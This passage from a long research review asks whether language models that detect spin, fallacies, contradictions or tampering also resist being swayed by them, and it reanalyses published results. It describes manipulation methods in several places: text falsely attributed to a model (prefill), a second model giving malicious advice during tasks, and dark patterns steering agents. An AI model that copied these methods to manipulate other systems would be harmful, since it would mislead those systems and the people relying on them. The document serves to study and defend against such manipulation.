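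With so few mistakes, there are almost no missed abstracts to compare with the detected ones, so this doesn't show that detection made no difference. Yun and colleagues do not report the shift separately for detected and missed abstracts in any model, so their results leave open whether the shift on an abstract is independent of detecting its spin.

### The two versions differ in more than wording

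Some of the shift may be a reasonable response to different information. Yun and colleagues print one full pair of abstracts, from a breast cancer trial comparing two drugs. Both versions give the same result for the primary outcome, the time until the disease progressed. The spun version calls treatment A "as effective as comparator B", and the unspun version calls it "not more effective".

The unspun version also adds that the drugs did not differ significantly in time to treatment failure and that 35.4% of patients on treatment A had died, against 33.5% on the comparator. It leaves out treatment A's higher rate of clinical benefit (42.2% against 36.1%) and longer-lasting responses (a median of 19.0 months against 10.8). A reader who ignored the tone would still have some reason to rate treatment A higher after reading the spun version.

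The same problem appears in a trial of a cervical screening method. The printed passage from the spun abstract gives a favourable result among women with mildly abnormal tests (14.4% against 11.4%), while the passage from the unspun abstract gives the non-significant result for all women (21.8% against 19.9%). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 after the spun abstract and 3 after the unspun one.

The gap of 3.38 points therefore combines the effect of wording with the effect of choosing which results to report, so these pairs do not isolate framing. Nobody has separated the two effects. The comparison with clinicians still holds, because they read the same texts and were influenced much less. Selective reporting is also a form of spin that a good detector should recognise, so a model that labels an abstract as spun has a reason to discount it.

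The rewriting may also have made detection too easy. Both unspun examples conclude that the treatment was not more effective than the comparator. A model that answered "no spin" whenever an abstract contained such a sentence would score well without comparing the claims with the results. Adding honest abstracts of successful trials would have tested this, because they contain no spin but reach favourable conclusions.

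### Models with better detection did not shift less

In an appendix, Yun and colleagues look separately at the six models with detection accuracy above 0.80 and find that these too were generally more susceptible to spin than the clinicians. They also observe that models rated spun trials more favourably regardless of how well they detected spin, but they do not report a correlation between detection and susceptibility scores.

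The rank correlation between detection accuracy and the benefit gap, calculated from the paper's scores for each model, is +0.09. A negative value would mean that models that were better at detecting spin were less influenced by it. The correlation is still +0.09 without the seven models that scored 0.52 or below on detection, which gave nearly every abstract the same label.

The pattern is the same when the models are grouped by detection accuracy. The table also includes results from three attempts to reduce the gap, described below.

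| Detection accuracy | Models | Benefit gap, original prompt | With correct labels | With the model's own labels | Detecting first, then rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 6 | 3.36 | 2.05 | 2.58 | 1.38 |
| 0.57 to 0.80 | 9 | 3.48 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 7 | 3.28 | 1.84 | 2.66 | 1.22 |
| All | 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

With 22 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.35 to +0.50. This excludes a correlation near the −0.79 that Nayan and colleagues found between detecting evaluations and being affected by the framing of harmful requests, but a modest protective effect is still possible. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because many of the models are closely related. Noise in the detection scores is a smaller concern, since the standard error of an accuracy measured on 60 abstracts is about 6 percentage points, while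 the models' accuracies range from 50% to 97%.

Differences in capability could be hiding a protective effect of detection, because a weak model may barely respond to an abstract's content and so have both poor detection and a small gap. The results for OpenBioLLM and Med42 fit this explanation. OpenBioLLM's detection accuracy rose from 0.51 in the 8B version to 0.83 in the 70B version, while its gap rose from 2.74 to 4.40, and Med42 shows the same pattern. But Llama 2's gap shrank from 3.50 in the 7B version to 2.69 in the 70B version, so size does not have a consistent effect on the gap.

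Llama 3 70B detected far more spin than BioMistral 7B (0.83 against 0.52), but its ratings also shifted far more (4.40 points against 1.67). A single ability underlying both detection and resistance cannot explain this result. BioMistral is not necessarily the better judge, though, since it may give similar ratings to everything.

### The slant carries over into summaries

Many people will read a model's summary of a trial instead of the abstract. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite every abstract in language a fifth-grader could understand, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini rate the treatments from these summaries alone. The benefit gap was 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini, nearly the same as on the original abstracts (2.50 and 3.57). The gap depended much more on which model rated the treatments than on which model wrote the summary.

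One of the trials tested a drug for children with leukaemia. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote from the spun abstract that girls who got the drug did better than boys and that using it was good for survival. When given the unspun abstract, it wrote that the drug was no better than the regular medicine. A summary can be faithful to a spun abstract and still pass on its slant, because the favourable results were already selected in the abstract. No human readers rated the summaries, so it is less certain how far they would mislead people.

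### Telling the models about the spin

Yun and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the gap between detecting spin and resisting it. The results bear on whether the two abilities are causally independent. The first prompt correctly stated whether the abstract contained spin. The second stated the model's own earlier answer to the detection question. The third required the model to answer the detection question and then give its rating in the same response. All three defined spin and told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract that contained it.

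The average benefit gap fell from 3.38 points to 1.94 with correct labels, 2.59 with the model's own labels, and 1.14 when the model detected spin first. Yun and colleagues conclude that suitable prompting can reduce the effect of spin. These results count against the strongest form of causal independence, in which information about the spin would make no difference. However, more than half of the original gap remained even with correct labels, so that information was not enough to remove the effect.

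It is less clear that the labels improved the models' judgement. A model could reduce its gap by taking a point or two off any abstract labelled as spun, which the prompt more or less told it to do. The other four ratings suggest something like this happened. Each figure below is the average rating of the spun versions minus that of the unspun ones.

| Rating | Clinicians | Models, original prompt | With correct labels | Detecting first, then rating |
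|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to patients | 0.71 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| Rigour of the methods | −0.59 | 0.28 | −1.43 | −0.64 |
| Importance of the study | −0.38 | 1.26 | −0.45 | 0.67 |
| Interest in the full article | 0.77 | 2.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Interest in another trial | 0.64 | 2.96 | 1.09 | 1.12 |

Correct labels lowered all five gaps by similar amounts, between 1.4 and 1.9 points. This introduced an error in the rigour ratings. Without labels, the models had rated the two versions almost equally, which is sensible because both report the same trial, but with labels they rated the spun version 1.43 points lower. They still rated the treatment as more beneficial in the spun version.

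The clinicians did the same on a smaller scale, rating the spun trials as less rigorous but more beneficial. Perhaps they sensed a problem with the reports and were influenced anyway, which would resemble detecting spin without resisting it. But they never answered a question about spin, and the unspun abstracts may have seemed more rigorous simply because they reported the main result more fully.

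Having models detect spin first reduced the benefit gap more than giving them correct labels did. The models' own detection was often wrong, so the extra reduction can't come from better information about which abstracts contained spin. The gap also fell no further in good detectors. It fell by 1.97 points among the six best and by 2.06 points among the seven models with accuracy of 0.52 or below. If recognising spin protected the models, the gap should have fallen most in the best detectors.

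A general increase in caution is a more likely explanation. If a model rates every abstract more cautiously, all its ratings fall, which leaves less room for a gap between the spun and unspun versions. In the cervical screening example, detecting spin first lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun version from 7 to 4 and its rating of the unspun version from 3 to 2. Yun and colleagues report average gaps but not the average ratings behind them, so we can't confirm this explanation for the models as a whole. Some models may also have detected spin better with the combined prompt than with the detection question alone.

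The results with the models' own labels suggest the same. Among the seven weakest detectors, the labels were nearly constant and so did not distinguish the two versions, but the gap still fell by 0.62 points, compared with 0.78 points among the six best. Most of the reduction may therefore have come from the definition of spin and the instruction to be sceptical. A cleaner experiment would add one condition with that text but no label, and another with randomly assigned labels.

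### A further 150 abstracts

Yun and colleagues later repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, all of which human reviewers had identified as containing spin. This time GPT-4o wrote the unspun versions, following the instructions that Boutron and colleagues had used. Average detection accuracy fell to 0.60, and the average benefit gap fell to 1.99 points. Any spin that GPT-4o left in its versions would lower both figures, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that models resist spin better outside cancer research.

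Correct labels reduced the gap from 1.99 to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. At first sight, the second result suggests that a model's detection has no effect on its susceptibility. But the labels were too inaccurate to test this. Suppose a model takes *D* points off every abstract labelled as spun. With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *FA*, its gap then falls by:

D × (H − FA) = D × (2 × accuracy − 1)

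The second form holds because half of the abstracts contained spin. Correct labels have an accuracy of 1, so *D* is the reduction they produced, 0.94 points. The models' own labels had an accuracy of 0.60, so they should reduce the gap by only about 0.19 points even if the models used them as readily as the correct ones, and a result near zero is not far from that.

The prompts with correct labels and those with the models' own labels were otherwise identical, so the difference between 1.05 and 2.00 shows that label accuracy mattered. Developers who want a model to use its own detection would first need that detection to be reliable. Detecting spin first also helped on the new abstracts, but less than on the original ones.

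### Newer studies measure only part of this

More recent work on spin has focused on detection. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 on 250 cancer trials from leading journals. It looked for spin indirectly, by asking the models whether each trial had met its primary outcome, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and then from the title and full abstract. Conclusions were suspected of spin if a model wrongly called the trial successful after reading them alone but corrected itself after reading the rest.

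The best model, o1, judged 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusions and 97% from the full abstract. Ten trials fitted the suspicious pattern. In six of them, the conclusions never mentioned the primary outcome, and in two others they stressed a subgroup or mixed primary and secondary outcomes. The last two were false alarms, in which the conclusions clearly named the better treatment but o1 mistook the control treatment for the new one. This method uses a model's susceptibility to spin, as shown by its errors, to detect spin. The number of cases it missed is unknown because nobody had labelled the 250 abstracts for spin.

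The same research group tested newer models on these trials in Windisch (2026), *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were 96% to 97% accurate at identifying whether a trial had met its primary outcome. When the researchers edited the abstracts to reverse the outcome, the models followed the edited text 96% to 99% of the time. Newer models therefore seem unlikely to misread a clearly stated result. They could still rate a failed treatment too favourably, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did after correctly recognising the spin, but neither study tested this.

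Direct detection can also be very accurate. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model scored 60 reference abstracts four times each. It detected all of the spin and correctly identified 91% of the abstracts without it. Smaller models have more trouble with some of the component tasks. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) asked open models of up to 8 billion parameters whether the outcome a trial reported matched the one it had planned to measure. A mismatch can reveal outcome switching, in which researchers quietly replace a disappointing measure with one that looks better. The best combination of three models was 90% accurate, but answering "different" every time would have scored about 79%.

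None of these studies measures how much spin changes a model's judgement. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) measures the effect of framing on medical answers, but the framing is in the patient's question rather than in the report of the evidence. No published study appears to have repeated both of Yun and colleagues' measurements on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed as detection has improved.

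## Other studies that score recognition and resistance in the same models

Four studies from 2026 also score recognition and resistance in the same models, though none tests framing alone. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether models accept false medical claims and whether they notice fallacious arguments for those claims. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues gave models misleading documents and asked them for advice. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models can tell that words attributed to them are not their own. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues had a second model give misleading advice during tasks such as online shopping.

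| Study | What counted as detection | What counted as influence | Closeness to framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Saying that the text contains a logical fallacy | Accepting a false claim | Fairly close: the argument around the claim changes, but the claim does not |
| Yu and colleagues | Using words such as "however" or "conflicting" about the documents | Giving dangerous advice later | Distant: the documents contain false statements |
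| Wang and colleagues | Saying that the attributed words are not its own | Answering as those words suggest | Distant: the pressure comes from the model's own supposed opinion |
| Robinson and colleagues | Giving a low value to the action that the bad advice recommends | Failing the task after the advice | Fairly close: the options stay the same, and the advice stresses some of their features |

Believing a false statement is a different failure from being swayed by wording, because a false statement gives a model a reason to change its answer. The four studies can still show whether models that recognise a problem with a text usually resist its influence.

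### Fallacious arguments often lowered acceptance

Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts. The false claims came from 140 social media posts, 300 short clinical scenarios, and real hospital discharge notes to which physicians had added one false recommendation. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk.

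According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, each claim appeared once in neutral wording and ten times with a fallacy, each time a different one. The models had to say whether each version contained false information and whether it contained a fallacy.

The models accepted 32% of the false claims when the claims were worded neutrally. Saying that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. Most of the other fallacies also lowered it or made no clear difference, and only two raised it in the pooled results. Science-Based Medicine gives acceptance rates of 35% when a senior clinician endorsed the claim and 34% when the prompt warned that ignoring it would have serious consequences.

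Omar and colleagues call the acceptance rate itself "susceptibility", but the clinician's endorsement shifted that rate by only about 3 points. The models also accepted 46% of the false claims in discharge notes and 9% of those from social media. The notes and posts contained different claims, so this gap does not isolate the effect of clinical style, as a comparison of paired frames would.

Most fallacies made the models more sceptical, and every model recognised more than 80% of the fallacies in its prompts. Science-Based Medicine suggests that the models became more sceptical because phrases such as "everyone knows" are strong cues that they have learned to associate with faulty reasoning. If this explanation is right, detection did protect the models, at least against crude arguments.

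The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the fall in acceptance. The neutral prompt asked the model to "indicate if it contains any medically incorrect information", while a sample prompt with the clinician's endorsement ended "Do you consider this statement medically correct?" A model accepts the claim by answering no to the first question and yes to the second. Braun found that models lean towards "no", which would raise acceptance in the neutral version and lower it in the other, even if the fallacy had no effect. This could explain some of the fall if the other fallacy prompts ended in the same way. It can't explain why the clinician's endorsement raised acceptance, and the endorsement's effect may have been larger than 3 points.

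The neutral prompt is also an unusual baseline because it tells the model to look for errors before the fallacy can influence it. The results therefore don't show how the same arguments would affect a model that was only summarising a discharge note.

All of the claims were false, so a model could do well by rejecting everything. Science-Based Medicine notes that the researchers could not distinguish real checking from cautious refusal. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports an extreme case in which MediPhi, a medical model, accepted 0% of the claims because it refused to answer almost every question. Putting true recommendations in the same fallacious wording would show how much of the resistance was just caution.

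Fallacy detection has a similar problem, because the models flagged fallacies in up to 62% of neutral prompts. A model with that false-alarm rate and a hit rate of 80% would have a d′ of only 0.54, although the two rates may come from different models.

The published accounts of the study give no correlation between the two scores, and their examples are mixed. GPT-4o did well on both, accepting 10.6% of the false claims and recognising 89.7% of the fallacies. Another model, probably gpt-oss-20B, accepted very few claims but was only moderately good at detecting fallacies. Omar and colleagues also combined resistance and detection into one robustness score by taking their geometric mean. Models that do well on both get a high score, but the score doesn't show how the two are related, because 0.9 and 0.4 give the same result as 0.6 and 0.6.

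The researchers recorded both answers on every run, so their data could show whether a model accepts fewer false claims when it flags the fallacy.

### Acknowledging a contradiction did not make advice safer

Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with retrieval-augmented models, which look up documents and use them to answer. Each test was a conversation with four questions. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. The user then says that the sources seem to contradict each other and asks which are correct, and finally asks what dose to take. Some of the documents contained added claims that there was no risk.

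A response to the third question counted as acknowledging the contradiction if it contained certain keywords. A language model then judged whether the final advice was dangerous.

| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Same, without counting "however" | Gave dangerous advice, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 21% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 11% | 39% |
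| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 18% |

Across these four models, acknowledgement and danger have a correlation of 0.99. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if detecting a manipulation protected models from it.

But the acknowledgement score is a poor measure of detection. The word "however" alone accounts for 41% to 68% of the flags, and Qwen2.5-7B loses its lead when that word doesn't count. The user has also just told the model that the sources conflict, so a model that mentions the contradiction may only be repeating the question. A model may also notice the contradiction and answer without mentioning it.

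Yu and colleagues tested for independence within each model by calculating:

Δ = P(danger | acknowledged) − P(danger | not acknowledged)

Δ was within 10 percentage points of zero for all four models. Yu and colleagues report that each passed an equivalence test with a margin of 15 points, and that Bayes factors favoured independence by more than 3 to 1 for every model except Llama-3-8B.

A margin of 15 points is too wide here because Mistral-7B gave dangerous advice in only 18% of conversations. Acknowledgement could prevent most dangerous advice and still count as making no difference. The 216 conversations per model also cover only six scenarios.

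Llama-3-8B's result is hard to reconcile with the other published figures. Given its rates of acknowledgement and danger, the standard error of Δ should be about 8 points. With a standard error that large, the model could pass the equivalence test only if the observed Δ was about 2 points or less. But a Δ that small should give a p-value well above the 0.178 that Yu and colleagues report for their test of whether Δ is zero.

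The judge's ratings are a larger problem. The small model that did most of the judging agreed with human raters at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A larger judge reached 0.38, while the human raters agreed with each other at 0.66. According to the humans, Qwen2.5-7B gave dangerous advice in 15% of cases instead of 67%. The two smaller judges also ranked the models differently from the humans, so the near-perfect correlation in the table may not be real.

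The judges often mistook a discussion of risks for dangerous advice. One prompt told Mistral-7B to begin by identifying contradictions, which raised its acknowledgement rate from 12% to 97%. The judge rated 18% of responses dangerous without this prompt and 57% with it, while human raters found 6% and 5%. This error could hide a protective effect of acknowledgement or make acknowledgement look harmful when it isn't.

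The human ratings are therefore better evidence, and Δ in them ranges from −2.2 to +1.3 points across the four models. But Yu and colleagues had people label only 450 response pairs, spread over several comparisons. Even if one model had 100 pairs, half of them with an acknowledgement, and 15% of the advice were dangerous, the margin of error would be about 14 points. The human labels support independence without ruling out a substantial benefit.

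In the larger Qwen2.5 models (14B and 32B), Δ was significantly positive, so advice was more often dangerous after an acknowledgement. The judge rated 94% of the 32B model's final advice as dangerous, so Δ can't have been more than about 11 points for that model. An error-prone judge could produce a difference of that size.

Human raters found that acknowledgements often came with dangerous advice, in 77% of cases for the 14B model and 91% for the 32B model, though the samples were small. These figures must come from a selected set of conversations, because the same comparison gives 54% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is incompatible with that model's overall danger rate of 15% and a Δ near zero. It is therefore unclear whether acknowledgement predicts danger in the larger models.

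Yu and colleagues also looked for signs of recognition in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity. They trained a linear probe on that activity at the third question to predict whether the final advice would be dangerous. The probe's best accuracy was 0.645, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They conclude that the model represents information about the danger but does not use it when making recommendations.

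The probe is weak evidence for this. Its accuracy was highest at layer 0, where the activity mostly reflects the input words, and declined in deeper layers. The probe could have beaten chance by recognising the topic, if advice about cryptocurrency was more often dangerous than advice about vitamin D. Its training labels also came from the unreliable judge. A separate analysis of 100 responses found that the model gave two to four times more attention to words such as "conflicting" when its advice was dangerous. This suggests that the model had not simply lost track of the contradiction, but this too is only a correlation.

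Prompts that increased acknowledgement had mixed effects on safety. When the prompt encouraged models to express uncertainty, Qwen2.5-7B's acknowledgement rate rose from 51% to 87% and its danger rate fell from 67% to 35%. Human ratings also showed a lower danger rate, down from 15% to 8%. In Llama-3-8B, acknowledgement rose from 24% to 92%, but the danger rate scored by the judge also rose, from 39% to 47%. The prompt also asked for less definite answers, so even Qwen's improvement may not have come from better detection.

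### Claude Opus 4.5 often resisted without detecting

A double dissociation also requires resistance without detection, and Wang and colleagues found many examples in Claude Opus 4.5. They took trivial preferences that the model expressed consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, and attributed to it text that favoured the other option. They counted the model as detecting this if it later said, when questioned, that the text was not its own, and as resisting if its final answer did not follow the text.

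| Setting | Detected but followed the text | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 25% |
| B | 4% | 28% |
| C | 28% | 12% |

In 32% to 40% of trials, the model either detected the tampering but followed the text anyway, or resisted the text without detecting the tampering. The model never disowned text that nobody had tampered with, so false alarms don't explain the first kind of case. The second kind is less certain. Wang and colleagues used a deliberately conservative test that asked for a short answer with no reasoning, so the model may have detected tampering that its answers didn't report. Where it did not detect tampering, its firm preferences may explain why it resisted.

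Detection and resistance were still associated. In setting A, the model detected the text in about 35% of trials and resisted it in 49%. Combined with the table, these totals imply that it did both in about 24% of trials and neither in about 40%. It therefore resisted in roughly two-thirds of the trials where it detected the text, compared with 38% of those where it didn't.

That association doesn't show that detection caused the resistance. The question about authorship came after the model's answer, so a model that had just contradicted the text could infer from the disagreement that someone else wrote it. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

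### Models followed advice they could recognise as bad

Robinson and colleagues tested newer models on tasks closer to everyday use. In the October 2026 version of their study, six models had to find a safe download, choose which code change to accept, or pick the best of several online listings. Another model sometimes gave them persuasive advice, either helpful or malicious. In one example, the helpful advice described the very low price of a used convertible as a warning sign, while the malicious advice described it as a bargain. This difference is close to emphasis framing, although malicious advice could also contain false claims.

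On average, the models succeeded in 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice. Robinson and colleagues also had the models estimate the value of the outcomes each kind of advice led to. The estimates averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful, so the models could generally tell good options from bad ones.

| Model | Estimated value, bad option | Estimated value, good option | Success without advice | Success with malicious advice | Fall in points |
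|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.65 | +0.89 | 74% | 47% | 28 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.63 | +0.50 | 67% | 30% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.17 | +0.49 | 72% | 30% | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.49 | +0.43 | 72% | 28% | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.39 | +0.45 | 69% | 23% | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.51 | +0.47 | 73% | 25% | 48 |

This is fairly strong evidence that being able to recognise a bad option does not stop a model from choosing it. It is weaker evidence about detecting manipulation, because a model can know that a listing is a poor deal without noticing anything wrong with the advice. The published averages also can't rule out that the models followed malicious advice mainly in the tasks where they misjudged the option.

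The table also contains some evidence against independence. Gemini 3.6 Flash was best at distinguishing the good options from the bad and was least affected by malicious advice. Across the six models, the correlation between the gap in a model's estimates and its fall in success is −0.80. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.98 to 0.02, and the correlation shrinks to −0.26 without Gemini. The success rates also seem to come from few trials, since those for finding a safe download under malicious advice are all multiples of 25%.

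Robinson and colleagues then built a "vigilance harness", a program that used the models' own value estimates to decide whether to follow the advice. When the advice was malicious, the harness raised success from 31% to 67%, while a prompt warning that the advice might be malicious raised it only to 49%. The models' ability to recognise bad options seems to have protected them once the program made them use it.

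But the harness also reduced success with helpful advice from 91% to 74%. Both results with the harness are close to the 71% that the models achieved without advice, so on average it did no better than ignoring the advisor. It protected the models mostly by making them less responsive to advice in general, much as extra caution may have reduced the effect of spin.

An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, used a puzzle game called Sokoban. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved almost every puzzle on their own, but of the five models, GPT-5 was the best at resisting malicious advice and Grok 4 Fast was the worst. A model that is good at a task may therefore still follow bad advice about it. That version did not directly measure detection.

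### Whether detection and resistance both improve with scale

Larger models usually recall more facts and misread text less often, so we might expect them to detect more manipulation and be influenced less by it. Detection and resistance would then rise together across models, and comparing only models of similar ability could hide this relationship.

Omar and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, a large model, also did well on fallacy detection. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini almost never gave dangerous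 advice under the ordinary prompt, even when scored by the error-prone judge.

Questions with false premises offer some evidence that recognition and resistance go together, but none about scale. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots about recent news after subtly changing a fact in each question. GPT-5 detected only 36% of the false premises and was 19% accurate. The model that detected the most, 80%, came second in accuracy. Grok 4 was the most accurate, at 70%, but detected only 59%. Suzgun and colleagues attribute its lead to a stronger search for sources. The results fit their description of the two abilities as "partially independent", but they tested too few models to establish how strong the relationship is. False premises also differ from framing because they change the facts.

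Other results suggest that larger models can be easier to influence. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of dangerous advice rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion, while the rate at which models acknowledged contradictions hardly changed (44% and 43%). Part of the rise may be an artefact, because Yu and colleagues used a different judge for the largest model, which overestimated danger even more than the judge for the smaller models.

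*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found a similar trend with dark patterns, which are website designs that steer users towards choices they did not intend, such as preselecting expensive shipping. The designs succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter model in 38.5% of tasks and against a 72-billion-parameter model in 73.7%. Weaker models may be caught less often because they fail before they reach the dark pattern, and the larger models did complete more tasks. But that can't explain the results for the best agents, which completed almost every task when no dark patterns were present and still fell for 60% to 79% of the generated ones, compared with 31% for people. The study did not measure whether the agents detected the designs.

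Scale therefore seems to help with false medical claims, but there is no good evidence that it generally improves both detection and resistance. Even if it did, that would only be evidence that the two are related across models.

The October 2026 version of *Under the Influence* appears to include the newest models tested for both recognition and resistance. Its results give little support to the idea that larger models simply do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's lighter and cheaper line, did best on both measures, while Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's larger line, was worst at recognising bad options. All six models succeeded at least a third less often when the advice was malicious.

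## Experiments that tell the model about the bias

A correlation between detecting a frame and resisting it can come from a third factor, such as how capable the model is. Telling the model about the bias on a random half of the trials removes that problem. If detecting a frame protects a model, its answers should shift less on the trials where it is told about the frame.

When a warning reduces the framing effect, it may only have made the model more cautious, and the model might never have found the frame by itself. A specific warning that fails is more informative, because a model that still shifts after being shown the slanted words would probably have shifted after spotting them unaided. But most published warnings only mention cognitive bias or name one type of it, which gives the model less information than finding the frame would. Yun and colleagues gave models more specific information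 by labeling whether each abstract was slanted, and over half of the gap remained.

### Naming the experiment produced a framing effect

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) presents PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that repeats classic psychology experiments on language models. In the named condition, the prompt identifies the experiment the model is taking part in, for example a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the unnamed condition, the prompt presents the same task as a routine exercise. Each task also has a textbook version and an invented version with the same structure. For framing, the textbook version is the disease problem and the invented one is a fictional logistics failure.

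Bose crossed these two factors with three persona conditions: no persona, a sentence describing an agreeable character, and a sentence describing a sceptical one. Each combination ran 20 times with 8 to 12 items. The 41,904 published trials come from five completed experiments and two others that did not transfer well to language models.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. This open model from OpenAI is the only one that Bose tested on framing. The framing score is the share choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording. Conformity is the share of answers that follow five scripted participants who all misjudge the length of a line. The anchoring score is 0 if an arbitrary number has no effect on the model's estimate and about 1 if the model repeats the number. Sunk cost is the increase in decisions to continue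 a failing project when past spending is mentioned.

| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Conformity | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.392 | about 0.37 |
| Anchoring | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

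Naming the experiment created large framing and conformity effects and left the other two nearly unchanged. The anchoring scores depended on whether the model could answer without the anchor. The model ignored the anchor on general-knowledge questions and repeated it when asked about invented quantities, which is arguably sensible because the anchor was the only information available.

In the fifth experiment, the model had to divide points between two groups, and it often refused. Naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were based on a preference for Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups were based on a coin flip.

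The model was far more susceptible to framing when it knew that the study was about framing, which at face value is the opposite of what the protective view predicts.

### The label may be an instruction to play a part

The named prompt described the model as a participant in a study with a famous result but included no instruction to avoid the bias. A model could reasonably take that as a request to behave like a typical participant. In some of the conformity answers, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway, which looks like acting.

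The result with the sceptical persona suggests the same thing. This persona is "independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". When the named prompt included that sentence, the framing effect reversed, to −0.319 on the textbook item and −0.456 on the invented one. The sentence has no obvious bearing on whether to gamble with lives, but it would affect the answers of a model that was playing a contrary participant.

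Bose considers whether the model was repeating a remembered statistic. If it were, the effect should have been larger on the textbook item than on the invented one, but it was smaller. The model could still have learned the general script, in which people play safe over gains and gamble over losses, and applied it to new material. The comparison rests on one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 0.619 and 0.787 may reflect something peculiar to the logistics story. Each rate comes from about 160 answers, but they all respond to the same text.

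Bose ran only the conformity experiment on other models, and neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Llama 3.3 70B conformed when the prompt named conformity without a persona. It is unknown whether naming the bias creates a framing effect in any model besides gpt-oss-120B.

The unnamed framing results have another weakness. The model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, which left little room for a frame to change that rate. Suppose the rates were 99% under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording. Huang's formula separates a frame's strength from a model's leaning. It implies that, with a frame of the same strength, an undecided model would choose the sure option 64% of the time under the gain wording and 36% under the loss wording. A score of 0.020 is therefore compatible with a fairly strong frame.

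The sceptical persona happens to provide a check for a hidden framing effect. In the unnamed condition, it brought both rates down to around 50%, where a frame should have the most effect. The framing score on the textbook item was 0.037, with a margin of error of about 0.11, so a hidden effect of 28 points looks unlikely. On the invented item, the score was −0.144, the opposite direction from a human-like effect. The check is imperfect because the persona may have changed how the model approached the problem.

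The ceiling can't explain the result in the named condition, where the share choosing the sure option on the textbook item stayed at 99.4% under the gain wording but was only 37.5% under the loss wording. The label clearly changed the model's choices, but it may have done so by changing how the model interpreted its task. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether detecting a frame reduces the frame's influence on a model that is trying to answer well.

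### What a wrong label would show

Bose proposed but did not run an experiment with incorrect labels, in which the prompt would, for example, call the logistics problem a conformity study. If the label works by cueing the model to reproduce a particular famous result, the framing effect should disappear, because the problem has no group to conform to. If the model instead behaves differently whenever it identifies a prompt as a psychology experiment, the effect should be about as large as with the correct label.

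The effect could also survive because the model worked out from the problem itself that this was a framing study. Asking the model in a separate conversation which experiment the text comes from would show whether it can identify the task. A label that mentions a psychology experiment without naming one would not settle this. Another label could describe a fictitious finding, that people take risks over gains and avoid them over losses. If the model's choices then reversed, it would be acting out whatever result the prompt described.

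A further condition would name the framing effect and ask for an answer that does not depend on the wording. This would directly test whether telling the model about the effect protects against it, since the model would have both the information and an instruction to use it.

### Describing a bias can strengthen it

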